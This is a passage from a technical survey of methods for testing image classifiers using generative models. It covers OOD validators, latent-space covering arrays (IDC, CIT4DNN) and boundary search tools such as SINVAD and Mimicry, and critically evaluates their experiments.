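The weight $\lambda$ sets how strongly the search favours pictures that resemble the training data. At each step, the program changes the pixels in the direction that raises this sum fastest, within DeepXplore's limits on alterations. It keeps a picture if the classifier appears to misclassify it and the score is above the threshold, and it stops searching from a seed after 30 steps.

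With 200 seeds per network, the combined search found 191 accepted failures on the four MNIST networks, while ordinary DeepXplore, with the validator used only as a filter, found 36. On SVHN, the combined search found 141 and ordinary DeepXplore found 85. The gain was largest on the smallest MNIST network, where accepted failures rose from 1 to 29. The average time to produce an accepted test fell from 4.7 minutes to 1.7.

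Dola and colleagues also report that their method eliminates invalid tests, but this is true by construction, since the same VAE guides the search and checks the results. A gradient search tends to exploit errors in whatever it maximises, so some of the 191 may be images that the VAE scores too highly. A second generative model could have provided an independent check, but they used one only on tests from the three existing tools. The experiment does show that guiding the search takes less computation than filtering afterwards, if one accepts the VAE's classification of tests as valid or invalid.

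### Outliers and retraining

In *Cats are not fish*, Berend, Xie and colleagues (2020) had already argued that testing tools should identify which of their inputs are OOD. A tool can report thousands of errors, and developers need to know whether each one comes from a defect in the model or from an outlier that the model never had the data to handle. The study covered 42 networks, 451 experimental configurations and 1.2 million tests. Taking the data distribution into account in both testing and retraining gave results up to 21.5% better than retraining that ignored it.

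In a short follow-up, *Distribution Awareness for AI System Testing*, Berend (2021) added 10,000 generated errors to a network's original training data, retrained the network, and tested it on 2,000 other generated errors. Networks retrained on in-distribution errors were 10.05% more accurate than networks retrained on randomly chosen errors. When all the added errors were out-of-distribution, accuracy fell by 54.62% on average.

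That is a large penalty, but the 2,000 test pictures were generated errors, not a sample of inputs from use, so the result provides little information about $\theta$. Another of Berend's results is evidence against the idea that OOD inputs are the ones a network can't handle. In one MNIST experiment, adding the OOD check reduced the number of misclassified tests by 13%, from 12,332 to 10,757, and the number of correctly classified tests by 79%, from 999 to 208. The network had evidently classified many pictures correctly that the detector rejected as OOD. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) make the general point about monitors that screen a network's inputs during use. They argue that developers should judge a monitor by how well it discards wrong predictions, not by how well it recognises OOD data.

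### The threshold depends on the anomalies

Images of clothes are so different from digits that they are a poor guide to setting a validator's threshold. Suppose that digits score between 80 and 100 on some validator and clothes score between 0 and 20. Any threshold between 20 and 80 separates the two perfectly. But a smudged 5 that scores 50 passes if the threshold is 40 and fails if it is 60, and comparing digits with clothes doesn't show which threshold is better. If the tester instead used handwritten letters as anomalies, and these scored up to 70, the threshold would have to be above 70 to reject them all, and the smudged 5 would be rejected too.

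The check with a second generative model suggests that this problem is real. Dola and colleagues repeated their study with PixelCNN++, which predicts each pixel from the previous ones and computes the image's density directly. It separated digits from clothes as well as the VAE did, again with an F-measure of 0.99. But it rejected every DLFuzz test on MNIST, including those for the network on which the VAE had rejected fewer than 1%. On SVHN it rejected more than 60% of DLFuzz's tests, compared with the VAE's 9% to 20%. The two models gave similar results for DeepConcolic, so the finding for that tool looks fairly reliable, but their results for DLFuzz differ too much to establish what share of its tests is invalid.

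Generated tests are usually altered real images, which are much harder to classify as in or out of the training distribution than images from another dataset. Hu, Guo and colleagues (2022) note in *An Empirical Study on Data Distribution-Aware Test Selection for Deep Learning Enhancement* that existing out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors mainly aim to tell whole datasets apart, such as MNIST and Fashion-MNIST.

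Berend set the threshold without the second dataset, at the 99th percentile of the training data's OOD scores. This is simpler, and the tester knows in advance that it will reject about 1% of ordinary data. But the tester still has to choose the percentile, and there may be no natural cut-off. According to *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020), a network's performance falls gradually as inputs move away from the training distribution, which is a reason to test performance on OOD inputs rather than exclude them.

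### Foreign pictures with high likelihood

A more basic difficulty is that generative models sometimes assign higher likelihood to pictures unlike their training data than to the training data itself. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow, a model that computes densities exactly, on CIFAR-10. They then measured how many bits per pixel value it needed to encode various pictures, where fewer bits mean a higher likelihood.

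| Glow trained on | Test pictures from the same dataset | Pictures from a foreign dataset |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN) |
| Fashion-MNIST | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST) |

A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers, so the gap in the first row is about 3,300 bits per picture. The model assigned the higher likelihood to pictures of house numbers, which it had never seen. Nalisnick and colleagues found the same pattern with VAEs and PixelCNN, the predecessor of PixelCNN++.

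A model can assign a high density to a picture and still rarely generate anything like it, which makes the result less surprising. For example, if a model treats each of the 3,072 numbers as an independent draw from a standard normal distribution, the single most likely picture is zero everywhere. The squared values of a typical sample add up to about 3,072, so its log-density is about 1,536 lower. The model would almost never generate a picture close to all zeros, but a density-based validator would give that picture the highest possible score. Nalisnick and colleagues similarly trace the effect in a simplified version of Glow to the variances of the two datasets, together with their locations and the curvature of the model.

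The effect runs in only one direction, since a model trained on SVHN does not assign higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10 images than to SVHN images. Dola and colleagues say they chose MNIST and SVHN because models trained on them avoid the problem. That was sensible for a first study, but it means their error rates come from favourable cases. With a VAE trained on CIFAR-10, an image unlike the training data could pass the check easily.

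### Unusual inputs that matter

A filter can reject inputs that the system will meet in use, and this is the objection that matters most to the choice of aim. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *DistXplore*, show altered digits, house numbers and clothes that Dola's method classes as invalid although people can still recognise them. They argue that training data cover only part of the valid inputs, and that a digit written in an unfamiliar style is OOD but could easily turn up in use. Similarly, if a driving dataset had no white trailer against a bright sky, a validator would probably reject that scene, and the developers would lose a test they needed.

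A validator that rejects few genuine inputs can still distort the estimated failure rate. On SVHN, the validator rejected 2.4% of genuine test pictures. In the earlier example with three regions, rare inputs made up only 1% of use but caused 17% of the failures. A filter that rejected 2.4% of real inputs could remove that whole region, and the tester would then estimate $\theta$ at about 1.5% instead of 1.77%.

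Dola and colleagues partly answer this objection by deploying the filter as well. In their "defensive" design, an OOD detector screens each input during use and returns an error if the input doesn't resemble the training data. The network then only has to work on accepted inputs, and testers examine the detector separately on a wider range. The rejected tests are therefore irrelevant to the network, provided that testing and deployment use the same detector. The design also requires a safe response to an error. A program that sorts post can pass an envelope to a person, but a car at motorway speed has fewer safe options. If the deployed system has no detector, the answer fails because the network will still produce outputs for the kinds of input that were excluded from testing.

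### What later work does instead

DistXplore does without a generative model as judge. It limits how many pixels an alteration may change and by how much, on the assumption that a small enough change preserves what the picture shows. It then uses the distribution to steer a whole set of tests. The search alters pictures of one class until the network's internal values for them resemble its values for training pictures of another class. To compare two sets of values, $X$ and $Y$, it uses the maximum mean discrepancy,

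$$\overline{k(x,x')} - 2\,\overline{k(x,y)} + \overline{k(y,y')},$$

where $k$ measures the similarity of two items and the bars denote averages over all pairs. The result is zero if the two sets are identical.

Wang and colleagues wanted DistXplore to find errors that existing defences would miss. On one MNIST network, a detector of manipulated inputs caught 58% of DistXplore's errors but all the errors from a VAE-based generator of in-distribution tests. Staying close to the training data had not made the VAE-based generator's errors harder to catch. Like DLFuzz, though, DistXplore can only generate tests that are close to its seeds.

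For retraining, Wang and colleagues deliberately collect tests at many distances from the other classes, including OOD tests. They report an accuracy gain 5.2% larger on average than that of competing tools, measured on errors from several kinds of generator. The harmful case in Berend's study added only OOD errors, whereas DistXplore adds a mixture, so the two results need not conflict. Hu and colleagues, who retrained 71,280 models, found that the best way to select data depends on the data the network will receive. When more than 70% of the new data was OOD, random selection beat all the specialised methods they tested. They therefore use an OOD detector to sort new data rather than to discard any of it. From the in-distribution part they pick the examples the network is least certain about, and from the OOD part they pick representative ones.

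Dola (2023), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Deep Generative Models*, still filters tests but no longer treats passing the filter as enough. Dola cites the Tesla crash as a reason to test rare inputs systematically. The method lets the tester choose how dense a region of the latent space to draw tests from, including the sparse outer regions where rare inputs lie.

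## Covering the training distribution systematically

A set of tests can pass a validator and still have little variety. If a generator produced a thousand thin, upright 1s, the validator would accept them all, but the tester would learn nothing about how the network handles thick or slanted digits. *Input Distribution Coverage* (IDC; Dola, Dwyer and Soffa, 2023) proposes a measure of how much of the training distribution a set of tests covers. *CIT4DNN* (Dola, McDaniel and colleagues, 2024) presents a generator whose tests reach full coverage on this measure, among either typical or rare inputs.

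Neither method uses the internals or scores of the system under test. Both rely on a VAE trained on the same data as the system, so a tester can reuse the tests for every network trained on that data.

### Dividing up the latent space

Handwritten zeros vary in slant and stroke thickness, so a thorough test set would include thin slanted zeros as well as thick upright ones. For most datasets, nobody has a full list of such features, so IDC uses the VAE's latent coordinates instead, even when they don't match features people can name.

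VAE training pushes the latent vectors towards a standard normal distribution, in which each coordinate independently follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. IDC divides each coordinate's range into $p$ intervals of equal probability. Interval $j$ runs from $Q\left(\frac{j-1}{p}\right)$ to $Q\left(\frac{j}{p}\right)$, where $Q(u)$ is the value below which a fraction $u$ of the area under the bell curve lies. With four intervals, the boundaries between them are −0.674, 0 and 0.674.

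Covering every combination of intervals is usually impossible. The VAE that Dola and colleagues trained on MNIST for CIT4DNN has nine useful coordinates, and dividing each into 20 intervals gives $20^9$ combinations, about 500 billion. For several of their datasets, they put the number at around $10^{81}$. *Manifold for Machine Learning Assurance* (Byun and Rayadurgam, 2020) first proposed measuring coverage in a latent space, and Byun and colleagues later defined it as the share of all combinations that the tests reach. This measure works when there are few combinations, such as the 100 from two coordinates with ten intervals each.

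They therefore borrowed combinatorial interaction testing from ordinary software, which covers all combinations of a few factors at a time. A $t$-way combination picks $t$ of the $k$ coordinates and one interval for each, so there are

$$\binom{k}{t}\,p^t$$

of them. For the MNIST example with $t = 3$, that is 84 × 8,000, or 672,000, and a single test covers 84 at once. The bet is that a failure depends on two or three features together, such as a thin stroke with a steep slant, and seldom on all nine.

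To measure the coverage of existing tests, IDC first removes out-of-distribution pictures with a separate detector. It encodes the rest, takes the mean $\mu$ of each coordinate and records which combinations each picture covers. It ignores "noise" coordinates, which the VAE has learned not to use. In a small example with five coordinates and four intervals each, there are 20 one-way combinations. Three pictures covered 11 of them, or 55%, and two well-chosen latent vectors covered the other nine.

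Dola and colleagues checked the measure on dSprites, an artificial dataset of white shapes on a black background whose features are known exactly: shape, size, orientation and two position coordinates. Pictures with only the first two of six sizes covered 60.6% of the three-way combinations. Adding about 12,000 pictures of a third size raised this to 70.9%, while adding about 221,000 more pictures of the first two sizes raised it only to 63.2%. Coverage therefore rose much more with new kinds of picture than with more of the same. Orientation was the exception, probably because a new angle doesn't always produce a new picture. A square, for example, looks the same after a quarter turn. These results are good evidence that IDC tracks variety when the features are few and clean. Photographs are a harder case because their true features are unknown.

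### Covering arrays

CIT4DNN works in the reverse order, first listing the combinations that the tests must contain and then generating images that contain them. The list is a covering array, a table with one row per test and one column per coordinate, in which every $t$-way combination appears in at least one row.

Suppose slant and thickness are the only two coordinates, with ten intervals each. A one-way array needs only ten rows, because the first row can use the first interval of both coordinates, the second row the second interval of both, and so on. Every interval then appears, but each slant interval appears with only one thickness interval. A two-way array needs 100 rows, one for each pair of intervals.

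With nine coordinates, 20 intervals per coordinate and $t = 3$, the array must have at least 8,000 rows, because any three columns must contain all 8,000 combinations. CIT4DNN's greedy algorithm needed 14,658 rows for typical MNIST inputs. For each row, the program draws a number from every listed interval, and the VAE's decoder turns the resulting vector into an image. Dola points out that the method could also work with a GAN, because it needs no encoder.

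The array depends only on the number of coordinates, the intervals and the chosen part of the latent space, so the same array can be used for images of digits and images of clothes. Shuffling its columns gives another valid array, since all the coordinates have the same distribution, so a tester can get a second batch of tests with almost no extra work.

### From a probability band to a shell

To generate rare inputs, CIT4DNN restricts the array to latent vectors at unusual distances from the origin. The distance, or radius, of a vector is

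$$r = \sqrt{z_1^2 + z_2^2 + \dots + z_k^2}.$$

For a standard normal distribution, $r$ follows the chi distribution with $k$ degrees of freedom. The tester chooses a probability range, such as 0.97 to 0.99, and the program converts its endpoints into radii. The vectors whose lengths fall between these radii form a shell.

With two coordinates, one can do the conversion by hand, because the radius exceeds $r$ with probability $e^{-r^2/2}$. The central 99% leaves 0.5% beyond its outer edge, so that edge is at $\sqrt{-2\ln 0.005} = 3.255$. The central 97% leaves 1.5%, so its outer edge is at $\sqrt{-2\ln 0.015} = 2.898$. The rare vectors on the outside are those between these two circles.

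Dola and colleagues divide each coordinate of this example into four intervals:

| Interval | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| $p_1$ | −3.255 | −0.674 |
| $p_2$ | −0.674 | 0 |
| $p_3$ | 0 | 0.674 |
| $p_4$ | 0.674 | 3.255 |

Two coordinates with four intervals each make 16 rectangles. The four in the middle contain no rare vectors, because even their farthest corners are only 0.95 from the origin, so the program rules them out. For one-way coverage it returns six rows:

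$$(p_1,p_1),\ (p_2,p_4),\ (p_3,p_1),\ (p_1,p_2),\ (p_4,p_3),\ (p_4,p_4).$$

Each interval appears at least once in each column. Four rows are enough for this, for instance $(p_1,p_2)$, $(p_2,p_1)$, $(p_3,p_4)$ and $(p_4,p_3)$, although Dola and colleagues write that six are required. A greedy algorithm does not always find the smallest array.

Next, the program draws a vector for each row. For $(p_2,p_4)$, the first coordinate must lie between −0.674 and 0 and the second between 0.674 and 3.255. Most such vectors are too close to the origin to be rare. When this happens, the program notes the sign of each coordinate, writes $v_1 = z_1^2$ and $v_2 = z_2^2$, and passes three conditions to a constraint solver:

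$$0 < v_1 \le 0.454, \qquad 0.454 \le v_2 \le 10.6, \qquad 8.40 \le v_1 + v_2 \le 10.6.$$

Working with squares makes the distance condition a simple sum, which solvers handle quickly. One solution is $v_1 = 0.04$ and $v_2 = 9$. Taking square roots and restoring the signs gives the vector (−0.2, 3), whose radius of 3.01 lies inside the shell.

A solver does not choose randomly among the vectors that meet the conditions, so the tests it finds in a thin shell are not a random sample of that shell. Their failure rate is therefore a biased estimate even for that shell, and importance weighting cannot correct the bias because the sampling probabilities are unknown.

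### More failures in the tail

Dola and colleagues used CIT4DNN to test whether rare inputs cause more failures. They trained or obtained two networks for each of five datasets: MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, SVHN, TaxiNet and Udacity. The TaxiNet networks estimate an aircraft's heading from pictures of a runway, and the Udacity networks choose a steering angle in simulated driving. All tests used 20 intervals and three-way combinations.

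The experiment compared five bands of the latent distribution. D1 is the central 99%. D2 and D3 are outer parts of D1, with D2 running from 49% to 99% and D3 from 94% to 99%. D4 runs from 99% to 99.99%, and D5 from 99.99% to 99.9999%, so D5 holds only about one latent vector in 10,000. The numbers below are averages over ten runs.

| Dataset | D1 failures / tests | D1 rate | D5 failures / tests | D5 rate |
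|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 768 / 14,658 | 5.2% | 3,145 / 16,073 | 19.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 4,341 / 17,777 | 24.4% | 4,953 / 18,366 | 27.0% |
| SVHN | 5,537 / 29,702 | 18.6% | 7,320 / 29,717 | 24.6% |
| TaxiNet | 1,739 / 13,504 | 12.9% | 2,626 / 15,446 | 17.0% |
| Udacity | 1,567 / 26,028 | 6.0% | 1,559 / 26,071 | 6.0% |

On MNIST the rate rose steadily, through 8.2% in D3 and 11.3% in D4, and nearly quadrupled overall. It rose by about a third on SVHN and TaxiNet and by a tenth on Fashion-MNIST. Dola and colleagues conclude that failures become denser as inputs become less probable.

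The Udacity rate did not rise. Dola and colleagues suggest that this could be because the number of tests stayed the same, but the number of SVHN tests also barely grew, and their failures increased by 32%. A likelier reason is that the Udacity VAE covers the data poorly. It scored 27% on a measure of how many real pictures have a similar generated picture, against 75% for MNIST and 90% for TaxiNet. If a VAE reproduces so little of the data, the distance of a latent vector from the origin may be a poor measure of how unusual the road scene is.

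Even taken at face value, the failures in D5 would hardly affect the overall failure rate. If inputs in use followed the latent distribution, MNIST's D5 would contribute 0.0099% × 19.6%, or about 0.002 percentage points, while D1 would contribute about 5.2. The case for testing that far out depends on whether failures there are unusually harmful or such inputs are more common in use than in the training data.

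### What the failures are

The main difficulty with the experiment is its oracle. Nobody labelled the pictures. Instead, as in DeepXplore, any disagreement between two networks counted as a classification failure. For the runway and driving data, a failure required the two outputs to have opposite signs and differ by more than 5% of the output range.

When two classifiers disagree on a real picture, at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate on real data can't exceed the sum of their error rates. The Fashion-MNIST networks had accuracies of 93.58% and 92.26% on real test pictures, which puts the limit at 14.2%. Yet they disagreed on 24.4% of the tests in D1, the central band, which is supposed to contain typical inputs. For SVHN the limit is 8.3% and the rate was 18.6%, and for MNIST the limit is 2.4% and the rate was 5.2%. The tests in D1 must therefore differ from real test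 pictures in some way that affects the networks' predictions.

One possible cause is that the covering array includes every three-way combination, even those that real pictures seldom contain. If encoded pictures followed the standard normal distribution exactly, all these combinations would be equally common, and 10,000 pictures would cover about 71% of them. In the IDC experiments, the 10,000 real test pictures covered 59% for MNIST and 57% for Fashion-MNIST, so some combinations must be rarer in real data than they would be under that distribution. The VAEs used there fit the normal distribution less well than the type later used for CIT4DNN, so the effect is probably smaller in CIT4DNN.

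The generated pictures may also be flawed. A latent vector between those of a coat and a shirt can decode into a blur that is neither, and two networks may well label it differently. Dola and colleagues compared CIT4DNN's pictures with random ones from the same VAE, using standard measures of realism, and found no loss of quality. This shows that using the array doesn't make the VAE's pictures worse, but not that they are as clear as real ones.

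The study does not separate the two causes. A simple control would be to encode and decode the real test pictures and run both networks on the reconstructions. If the networks disagreed on 24% of the reconstructed clothes, the decoder would be the cause. If they disagreed on 14% or fewer, the unusual combinations would become the most likely cause.

The same doubt applies more strongly to the rise from D1 to D5, because the realism measurements covered only D1. If a third of the MNIST pictures in D5 were unreadable and the networks disagreed on half of those, the disagreement rate would rise from 5% to about 20%, even if the readable rare digits were no harder than typical ones. Dola and colleagues expect that going too far into the tail will produce inputs that do not resemble the training data, and they leave how far is too far to later work.

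The oracle also misses mistakes that both networks share, and these are probably most common on rare inputs. So the experiment supports only the claim that, on four of the five datasets, two networks disagree more often about pictures decoded from remote parts of the latent space. This claim is narrower than the published conclusion. It seems plausible that networks also fail more often on rare but valid inputs, but the experiment does not establish this.

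DeepHyperion-CS, an older tool, searches for digits that differ in features chosen by people. On a map of luminosity, orientation and pen moves, CIT4DNN's tests from D1 and D5 together were more varied than DeepHyperion-CS's, though CIT4DNN ran for under two minutes and DeepHyperion-CS for an hour. The tests from D5 were more varied than those from D1, but again this could reflect either unusual handwriting or distorted digits.

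### Latent density and image density

CIT4DNN calls an input rare if its latent vector lies in an improbable band. This is not the same as being a rare picture, because the decoder stretches some parts of the latent space and squeezes others. For a smooth decoder $G$ that never maps two vectors to the same picture and adds no noise, the density of pictures at $G(z)$ is

$$p_{\text{picture}}(G(z)) = \frac{p(z)}{\sqrt{\det\left(J(z)^{\top}J(z)\right)}},$$

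where $J(z)$ is the matrix of rates at which the pixels change with the latent coordinates. The denominator measures how much the decoder stretches the space around $z$. Where it stretches the space, it spreads the same probability over a greater variety of pictures, and each becomes less common.

Suppose a single latent coordinate with a standard normal distribution controls a digit's slant. Between −1 and 1, one unit of the coordinate changes the slant by 10 degrees, and further out it changes it by only 1 degree. The coordinate's density is 0.399 at 0 and 0.054 at 2, so it is about seven times as high at 0. But the density of slants is 0.399/10, or 0.040 per degree, at 0 and 0.054/1, or 0.054 per degree, at 2, so the less probable latent vector produces the more common slant.

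In many dimensions, a vector in an improbable band need not have a low latent density. A standard normal distribution is densest at the origin, although few vectors fall near it. With nine coordinates, the central 99% of vectors lie between radii of about 1.3 and 4.9. Dola sets the limits of each band by cutting off equal probabilities at both ends, so D5 consists of an outer shell, with radii from about 5.95 to 6.8, and an inner one, from 0.44 to 0.75. The latent density is more than 30 million times higher in the inner shell than in the outer one, and decoding a vector from the inner shell might well produce a very ordinary digit.

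The published algorithm builds a separate array for each of the two shells. However, the SVHN experiment used about 29,700 tests in every band, including D1, which has only one shell. A second complete array would have added thousands more tests. The reported failures may therefore come from the outer shell alone, but Dola and colleagues do not say so.

This approach also depends on how well the encoded training pictures fit the assumed normal distribution. Dola and colleagues state this requirement and measure the fit with the maximum mean discrepancy, which is zero for a perfect match. On CIFAR-10 it was 0.126 for one type of VAE and 0.016 for another. With the first type, a region that should be rare under the normal distribution could contain many ordinary pictures or none. Byun and colleagues avoid part of this problem by placing the cuts so that every interval of a coordinate holds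 the same number of training pictures, whatever the shape of the distribution. Combinations of intervals may still not be equally common.

A VAE also can't represent features that its training data lack. A covering array might combine white trailers and bright skies that appeared only separately in the training data. But if the data contained no trailers, 100% coverage would be no evidence of how the tested model handles them, because the measure counts only combinations of features the VAE has learned.

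### Random sampling and SINVAD

Instead of using a covering array, a tester can draw latent vectors at random. Byun, Vijayakumar and colleagues had proposed this in *Manifold-based Test Generation for Image Classifiers* (2020), using a VAE that also takes a class label. To test the digit 5, for example, their program decodes a random vector with the label 5 and counts a failure if the classifier returns anything else. It discards a failure whose latent vector is very close to that of an earlier failure with the same label, so that near-copies do not inflate the total.

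Dola and colleagues compared CIT4DNN with random sampling on three-way coverage and running time. On MNIST's central band, random sampling needed about 100,000 tests and 137 seconds to cover every combination, while CIT4DNN needed about 14,600 tests and 15 seconds. Across the five datasets, random sampling needed 3.3 to 7.2 times as many tests as CIT4DNN.

Most of that difference comes from the last few combinations. If all 672,000 combinations are equally likely, 14,658 random draws, the same number as CIT4DNN's tests, would cover about 84% of them on average. Dola and colleagues report no failure counts for random sampling, so the comparison does not show whether covering the remaining 16% finds enough additional failures to justify the effort. A tester who wants to estimate the failure rate may prefer random draws, because they represent the generator's distribution without weighting.

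In D5 the gap was far larger. Only about one random vector in 10,000 landed in the band. For MNIST, the program drew 1.5 billion vectors in an hour, kept 158,000 and covered only 88% of the combinations. CIT4DNN covered all of them in 74 seconds with about 16,000 tests.

This baseline is needlessly slow, though. In a standard normal distribution, a vector's direction and radius are independent, so a program can pick a random direction, pick a radius inside the shell and multiply the two. Every vector would then fall inside the shell. This would save most of the hour, but it would not guarantee full coverage. CIT4DNN's advantage in the tail is therefore its coverage guarantee, and whether it is also faster than a better random sampler is unknown.

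The other comparison was with SINVAD, which searched a VAE's latent space for pictures on which two networks disagree. SINVAD used its full five-hour limit on a graphics processor in every run, while CIT4DNN took less than 15 minutes on an ordinary processor. In the central band, CIT4DNN covered about five times as many combinations as SINVAD and found more failures on Fashion-MNIST and SVHN. On MNIST, SINVAD found more, with 842 failures to 671 from one pass of CIT4DNN. (The 671 differs from the 768 in the table above because this experiment used networks supplied with SINVAD.) When Dola and colleagues shuffled the array's columns and added a second pass, CIT4DNN reached 1,339 failures in 50 seconds.

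This is a strong result for CIT4DNN if the goal is to find many failures quickly, since one might expect a directed search to be much faster. It is weaker evidence for the value of systematic coverage. CIT4DNN's failures grew roughly in proportion to the number of tests, as they would with random sampling, and decoding thousands of vectors takes much less computation than running a search for each failure. Without failure counts for random sampling, one can't tell how much of the advantage comes from the array and how much from the low computation per test.

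In D4, CIT4DNN found more than 50 times as many failures as SINVAD and covered more than 50 times as many combinations. But SINVAD was not designed to stay in a chosen band, so it is arguably an unfair baseline. Dola and colleagues left the search-based version of Byun and Vijayakumar's method out of the rare-input comparison for much the same reason, because they thought it would be unfair to include a method that generates only normal inputs.

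Later papers criticise CIT4DNN's choice of test inputs. *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) objects that CIT4DNN spreads its tests over many combinations, leaving fewer for the uncertain regions around each seed. *Generating Realistic, Diverse, and Fault-Revealing Inputs with Latent Space Interpolation* (2025) argues that CIT4DNN concentrates on rare inputs, which may not expose a model's weaknesses.

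The first objection is correct, but the even spread is a deliberate choice, and a tester who already knew which regions were uncertain would need it less. The objection matters most when people have to judge every output. Checking 14,658 pictures by hand to find hundreds of real failures is a poor use of their time, and the tester would do better to start where the network's scores are close. An even spread is more useful for finding confident mistakes, which a search guided by those scores can miss. The second objection is a fair warning for testers who go into the tail, but they choose the band and can stay in the central 99%. The networks disagreed more often in the tail on most datasets, but until people have looked at the pictures, nobody knows how many of those disagreements are weaknesses of the classifier and how many are failures of the generator.

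## Steering a generator towards the decision boundary

A program can search for inputs near the decision boundary without covering the whole latent space. It runs the classifier on each picture it generates and uses the result to decide which latent vectors to change next. SINVAD does this with a VAE, Mimicry with a GAN and HyNeA with a diffusion model. Reaching the boundary is easier than telling whether the classifier has failed there, because people often can't agree on what the resulting pictures show.

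### SINVAD

Kang, Feldt and Yoo (2020), in *SINVAD*, start from a real test picture, such as a 4, and encode it with a VAE. For MNIST the latent vector has 400 numbers. The program adds random noise to this vector many times to make a population of variants, decodes each variant into a picture and runs the classifier on it. It then gives each picture $i$ the value

$$f(i) = \begin{cases}\infty & \text{if the classifier still returns the seed's class,}\\ |E(i)-E(i_0)| & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

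where $i_0$ is the seed and $E$ is the encoder. Lower values are better. Suppose that the classifier returns 4 for one variant, 9 for a second at a distance of 6 from the seed, and 9 for a third at a distance of 4. The program rejects the first and prefers the third to the second. To make the next generation, it cuts two good vectors at the same point, joins the front of one to the back of the other, and adds a little noise.

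This formula uses only the classifier's answer, not its scores, but the search still tends to end just across the decision boundary. A straight line from the seed to a vector that gives a 9 has to cross the boundary, and a vector just past the crossing has a lower value because it is closer to the seed.

*Deceiving Humans and Machines Alike* (Kang, Feldt and Yoo, 2024) checked this by averaging the gap between the classifier's two highest scores across 10,000 pictures for each of the first two datasets and 200 for the third.

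| Dataset | SINVAD's pictures | Real test pictures |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.064 | 0.996 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.133 | 0.919 |
| ImageNet-32 | 0.042 | 0.195 |

ImageNet-32 is ImageNet with its photographs shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. The classifier gave similar scores to its top two classes even on real photographs, so the small gap on ImageNet-32 is less impressive than the one on MNIST.

### Searching latent vectors instead of pixels

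The case for SINVAD depends on its pictures being more meaningful than those from a search over pixels. In the 2020 paper, Kang and colleagues ran the same kind of search over pixels and over the latent space, from random starting points. They looked for an image with a set value of surprise adequacy, which measures how unusual a network's internal values are compared with those for its training data. Both searches reached that value, but the pixel search produced something like static and the latent search produced a recognisable digit.

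The later paper added a human study. For each of 100 seeds from MNIST and 100 from EMNIST, a dataset of handwritten letters, Kang and colleagues made three pictures on the boundary between the same two classes, one with SINVAD and two with standard attacks that change pixels. About 300 people per dataset rated how much each picture resembled each class, from 1 to 5. The "confusion score" is 5 minus the difference between the two ratings, so a clear 7 rated 5 for "7" and 1 for "9" scores 1, and a picture rated 3 for both scores 5.

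In groups of pictures that included the real seed, SINVAD's picture was the most confusing 55% of the time on MNIST and 58% on EMNIST, compared with 25% expected by chance. Kang and colleagues argue that a realistic search space should produce this result. A pixel attack can fool a network with noise that leaves a 7 looking like a 7, but a search limited to realistic digits can fool a good network only by finding digits that are ambiguous.

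That seems right, and it's good evidence that latent search changes what a picture shows. It is also a problem for anyone using SINVAD to find failures, because mistakes on such digits are excusable. Kang and colleagues checked separately that the pictures weren't meaningless by adding the two ratings together. The average was 6.12 for SINVAD and 6.24 for real MNIST digits. This rules out static, which would get about 2, but not illegible digits, because a clear 7 gets 5 + 1 and a shape halfway between a 7 and a 9 gets 3 + 3, which are both 6.

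The VAE can also introduce errors before the search begins. When Kang and colleagues encoded and decoded one unusual 7, VAEs with small latent spaces turned it into a 3, a 4 or a 9. On ten classes from ImageNet-32, a classifier correctly labelled 67.4% of the original test pictures, 59.5% of those rebuilt by a very deep VAE and 32.6% of those rebuilt by a simple one. On photographs, a poor decoder can therefore cause more wrong answers than the search does, so a tester should compare accuracy on original and rebuilt pictures, a control that CIT4DNN's experiment lacked, before attributing failures to the classifier.

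### Confusable classes and differences between networks

SINVAD can also aim at a class that the tester chooses. The program gives an infinite value to every picture that the classifier doesn't put in that class. The search often fails, and Kang and colleagues use its success rate to measure how well the network separates two classes. If 1,000 attempts to turn 4s into 9s succeed much more often than 1,000 attempts to turn 3s into 4s, the network probably separates 4 from 9 less well than 3 from 4.

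To test this, they planted a fault in MNIST networks by mixing up a proportion $\alpha$ of the training labels between two digits that the original network rarely confused, such as 0 and 1. With $\alpha$ up to 0.1, the correlation between $\alpha$ and SINVAD's success rate was 0.877, compared with 0.525 for the error rate on the ordinary test set. On ImageNet-32 the figures were 0.829 and 0.454. When $\alpha$ was 0.2 or more, the test-set error rate correlated with $\alpha$ about as strongly as SINVAD's success rate did.

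I think this is SINVAD's most convincing result in favour of boundary testing, because it does not depend on what any single picture shows.

The planted fault was real but barely showed up in the test set results. The method is harder to use on an ordinary network, because a high success rate between 4 and 9 could mean that training data was mislabelled or that the two digits look alike, and a developer has no clean copy of the network to compare with.

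The 2020 paper also describes a search for pictures on which two networks differ, the use of SINVAD that Dola and colleagues later compared with CIT4DNN. Let $c$ be the class that the second network gives the seed. The program rejects pictures that the first network also puts in class $c$, and multiplies the distance from the seed by

$$m = 2 + N(i)_c - N'(i)_c,$$

where $N(i)_c$ and $N'(i)_c$ are the two networks' scores for $c$. If the first network's score is 0.1 and the second's is 0.9, $m$ is 1.2. If both are 0.1, $m$ is 2, so the program prefers the picture that divides the networks. The published rule doesn't actually require the second network to keep its answer, so a tester should discard any picture on which both networks switch to the same new class.

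Kang and colleagues tried this on house numbers with a nine-layer network and the larger VGG-19. They suggested that many grey backgrounds among the resulting pictures, for example, might mean that one network has trouble with them. They showed a few examples and called the results "far from conclusive".

### Choosing which boundary to approach

An untargeted search accepts any change in the predicted class. Starting from a 5, it might end at the boundary with 3, 6 or 8, whichever it reaches first. A targeted search looks for the boundary with one chosen class. On their project page, Weissl and colleagues argue that targeting is especially useful when only a few pairs of classes have a meaningful boundary between them. For example, a 7 can gradually become a 1, but a tester would learn little from an image halfway between a sneaker and a T-shirt.

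SINVAD could already run a targeted search, for a named class, in 2020, although Weissl and colleagues describe it as untargeted and present their own tool, Mimicry, as the first targeted boundary tester for deep learning. Mimicry's new contributions are choosing the target automatically from the classifier's scores and using a generator that gives the search finer control.

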